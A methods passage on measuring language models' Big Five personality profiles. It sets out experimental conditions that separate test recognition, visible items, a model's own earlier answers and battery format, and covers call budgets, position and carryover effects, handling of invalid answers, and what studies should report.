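| Condition | Also in the context |
|---|---|
| (a) Alone | Nothing |
| (b) Test named | A sentence stating that this is a Big Five personality questionnaire |
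| (c) Items visible | The items that come before the target in a random order, without answers |
| (d) Own answers | The same items, with the answers the model gave |
| (e) Replaced answers | The same items, with a 3 for every answer, or with the opposite of each answer (6 minus the answer) |
| (f) Battery | All the other items, and the answers the model has already written in the same response |

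Conditions (c), (d) and (e) should share one layout, such as a list with an answer field after each earlier item, left blank in (c). If the model's own answers appeared in a chat and the unanswered items in a list, a difference between the conditions could come from the layout. A list makes the model's answers look like part of the prompt instead of its own replies, so (d) is worth repeating as an ordinary conversation.

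Here is what each contrast estimates, with invented Extraversion scores:

| Contrast | What it estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b − a | Test recognition | 3.7 − 3.4 = 0.3 |
| c − a | Visible items | 3.7 − 3.4 = 0.3 |
| d − c | The model's own answers | 4.0 − 3.7 = 0.3 |
| e − d | The content of those answers | 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8 |
| f − d | Later items and joint output | 4.1 − 4.0 = 0.1 |

Three of these contrasts add up to the whole difference between single-item and battery presentation:

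f − a = (c − a) + (d − c) + (f − d)

In the example, 0.7 = 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1. The other two contrasts help to explain the parts.

### What each contrast still mixes together

**Test recognition (b − a).** The model may already recognize the test from a single item, in which case the contrast understates the effect of recognition. The name "Big Five" could also lead the model to draw on published profiles of chatbots.

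**Visible items (c − a).** Showing the other items can help the model recognize the test, but it also lengthens the prompt and may change how the model interprets the target item. In the example, naming the test has as large an effect as showing the items, so recognition alone could explain the effect of showing them. A study could check this by adding the test's name to condition (c). The name should make little difference there if the items matter only because they reveal the test.

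**Own answers (d − c).** A model's earlier answers usually fit what it would have answered next without seeing them, so the contrast can be close to zero even if the model relies heavily on them. Filled-in answers also show the model the response format, which blank fields do not.

**Content of the answers (e − d).** Replacing the earlier answers reveals any reliance on their content. However, a row of 3s is an unusual pattern, and it can't show whether the model is copying the answers or inferring a profile from them. Opposite answers describe a coherent person if the original ones did, but that person is usually less likeable, so the contrast mixes a change of profile with a change in desirability. Real people's answers, which Meyer and colleagues inserted, would make a more natural history.

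**Later items and joint output (f − d).** Comparing items at different positions helps separate the effect of seeing later items from the effect of the format change. Compared with (d), the battery shows the model 43 more items when it answers the first item and no more when it answers the last. Any difference on the last item therefore comes from the format or from differences in the earlier answers. Researchers who can edit the model's output can remove the differences in earlier answers by inserting the answers from (d) into the battery response.

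Batching questions can also change how much information about the person each prompt contains. In *SCBO*, models predicted people's survey answers more accurately with batches than with one question per prompt in 46 of 48 combinations of survey, model and number of example answers. But the batched questions also shared their examples, which were other answers by the same person. With one example per question and a batch size of 8, a single-question prompt contained one of the person's real answers and a batched prompt contained eight. Giving the single-question prompts all eight would show how much of the gain came from batching itself.

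### Calls for 44 items and 20 orders

If the researcher reads off the probability of each answer, conditions (a) and (b) need only one call per item, because there is no order to vary. The other conditions use the same 20 random orders.

| Condition | Calls |
|---|---|
| (a) Alone | 44 |
| (b) Test named | 44 |
| (c) Items visible | 44 × 20 = 880 |
| (d) Own answers | 44 × 20 = 880 |
| (e) Replaced answers, two versions | 2 × 44 × 20 = 1,760 |
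| (f) Battery | 20 |
| Total | 3,628 |

With sampled answers, (a) and (b) also need 20 repeats, which brings the total to 5,300. The 20 orders in (d) can run in parallel, but the calls within each order must run one after another. The opposite-answer version of (e) can start only after (d) finishes.

The smaller design takes about 3.5 million input tokens per model, using the earlier token estimates for a 44-item questionnaire. Nearly all of these tokens are used in (c), (d) and (e).

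Averaging the five possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, also avoids whole-point jumps when two answers are almost equally likely. However, Kreutner and colleagues advise against using these probabilities to simulate survey respondents. In two German election surveys, the probabilities matched the real answers less well than answers from a model restricted to the listed options. A study that uses probabilities should check some of its results against sampled answers.

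### The effect of position

Let rᵢₒ be the answer to item i in order o, and pᵢₒ the item's place in that order, from 1 to 44. A simple model is

rᵢₒ = μᵢ + β × (pᵢₒ − 1)/43 + error

Each item has its own average, μᵢ, so β compares each item with itself at different positions. It is the expected change in the response when an item moves from first to last.

Researchers should fit the model once to the raw answers, where β measures drift towards agreeing, and once to answers rescored so that high values are always desirable, where β measures drift towards desirable answers. Fitting it separately in (c) and (d) shows whether drift occurs only with earlier answers or also with earlier items alone.

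If an item's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 across orders, 880 independent answers give β a standard error of about 0.04. But in (d), the answers within an order are not independent, because one unusual early answer can affect all the others. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole orders, and 20 orders is fairly few for that.

Twenty random orders also spread the items unevenly across positions. On average, only about 16 of the 44 items come first in any of them. Using ten random orders and their reverses gives every item the same average position, 22.5.

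Position also matters in other tasks that put many questions in one prompt. Xie and Alanwar had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge whether comments were harmful and whether students' answers were correct, in batches of 25. Rearranging the other items in a batch changed 4% of decisions on items kept in first place, where the model had read the whole batch but not yet judged anything, and 10–12% on items kept elsewhere. Earlier verdicts may account for the gap. Swapping in the verdicts from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and swapping in the texts changed 9–26%. These results support testing the effects of visible items and earlier answers separately.

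### The effect of the preceding answer

A correlation between neighbouring answers in (d) doesn't show that one influenced the other, because a still earlier answer may have shifted both. A better method is to copy the context from (d) twice and change only the last answer before the target, to 2 in one copy and 4 in the other. Armstrong did this for yes/no questions. The effect per point is

γ = (answer after a 4 − answer after a 2) / 2

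γ is 1 if the model copies the number in the preceding answer and 0 if it ignores that answer. Each order has 43 targets because the first item has no preceding answer, so this takes 43 × 20 × 2 = 1,720 extra calls.

The sign of γ helps to identify the kind of carryover:

| Neighbouring items | Copying or habitual agreement | Inferred profile | Expected pairs in 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same keying | Positive | Positive | 79 |
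| Same trait, opposite keying | Positive | Negative | 78 |
| Different traits | Positive | Near zero | 703 |

The pairs with opposite keying are the most informative, and a random order contains only about four of them. A researcher could place more oppositely keyed items next to each other, but should then analyse those orders separately from the random ones.

A model may still be inferring a profile from the answers when γ is small, because changing one answer among 30 others barely affects that profile. Replacing all the answers, as in (e), can reverse it.

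### Changed answers behind a stable average

Individual answers can change while averages stay stable in other tasks too. When Xie and Alanwar put the same items into new random batches, 11–22% of the decisions on harm and student answers changed. But AUROC, a measure of agreement with human labels that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, stayed within 0.033 of its value when items were graded one at a time.

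They also found that trivial changes, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction, altered up to 4–8% of decisions, depending on the model and task. A personality study needs the same baseline, which it could get by repeating (d) with letters instead of numbers as item labels. It should then report the share of changed answers alongside the trait scores.

The effect was much smaller for clear-cut judgements, with only 3–4% of decisions changing when the models decided whether a review was positive. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, still changed 6–15% of their decisions on the two ambiguous tasks. Personality items have no obvious right answer for a model, so they may be more like these ambiguous tasks.

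### When a battery fails

A model given a whole questionnaire can return too few answers, too many, or answers that belong to the wrong items. *UNICBench* (2026), a test of counting skills, asks all the questions about a document together and tells the model to skip none and to give exactly as many answers as there are questions.

The right number of answers doesn't guarantee that they match the items. If a model skips item 10 of a 44-item questionnaire and adds an extra number at the end, the list still has 44 answers, but 35 items have the wrong one. Asking for the item's label next to each answer makes such errors visible. *Auto-Demo Prompting* (2024) has the model repeat each whole question before answering it, so that its earlier outputs serve as examples for the later ones. In a personality study, this could strengthen carryover, so short labels are safer.

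Large batches can also reduce the quality of answers that look valid. *Batch Prompting* (2023) found that performance fell as batches grew, and suspected that mistakes in early answers spread to later ones. The size at which this becomes serious varies:

- In *BatchGEMBA* (2025), where models judged translations, GPT-4o kept only 2% of its original quality at a batch size of 16. GPT-4o-mini was stable at the larger batch sizes.
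- In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), which tested grammar correction with 1 to 120 sentences per prompt, the three most capable models did best with 15.
- For survey answers, *SCBO* found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best with roughly 8 to 16 questions.

A decline is visible on these tasks because they have correct answers or human answers to compare with, but a model's default personality profile has neither. If a model attends less to a long battery and answers 4 to every item, the output still looks complete. Researchers can check for this by comparing the number of identical answers in a row with the number in (d).

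How researchers handle failures matters too. In the experiments of Tosato and colleagues, one invalid answer invalidated the whole run. If each answer has a probability e of being invalid, independently of the others, the share of 44-item runs that survive is

(1 − e)⁴⁴

If e is 1%, only 64% of the runs remain, or about 13 of the 20 orders. If e is 5%, only 10% remain. With the 300-item IPIP-NEO, 95% of the runs are lost even when e is 1%.

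The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. A model might sometimes refuse to answer whether it is depressed, saying it has no feelings. Discarding those runs keeps only the ones in which it answered the question, and its other answers may differ in those runs. In single-item presentation, the same refusal removes only one answer, so the same exclusion rule can create a difference between the conditions. Researchers should analyse the data both with whole runs removed and with only the invalid answers removed, using the same item orders in every condition. In (d), an invalid answer also stays in the context of later items unless it is replaced, so the study should state whether it was replaced and with what.

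### What to report

*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration research, prefers one question per call if cost is no concern. It accepts several questions per prompt when researchers have tested the effect of question order and shown that the answers don't differ much from single-question ones. Readers also need the following details to interpret a score:

| Detail | What to state |
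|---|---|
| Presentation | Single-item, sequential or battery, with the full prompt and whether it names the test |
| Batch size | The number of items per prompt, and how the researchers grouped them |
| Order | Fixed or random, the number of orders, and whether all models and personas received the same ones |
| Context resets | After each item, batch, questionnaire or persona |
| Reasoning text | Whether the model reasoned before answering, and whether that text stayed visible for later items |
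| Reliability | Whether alpha was calculated over repeated runs, personas or models, and how many |
| Exclusions | The number of invalid answers and discarded runs in each condition, and the rule for retries |

If a model's reasoning text stays in the conversation, its next answer depends on that reasoning as well as on its previous rating. Some systems remove reasoning text automatically, so two studies can both report "sequential presentation" even though their models had very different contexts.

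How the items are presented can affect which models are excluded, even when every answer is valid. Meyer and colleagues report that they excluded no items, but two models ran out of memory on the IPIP-NEO when the context included earlier items. In such cases, a comparison of the two presentations should use only the models that completed both.
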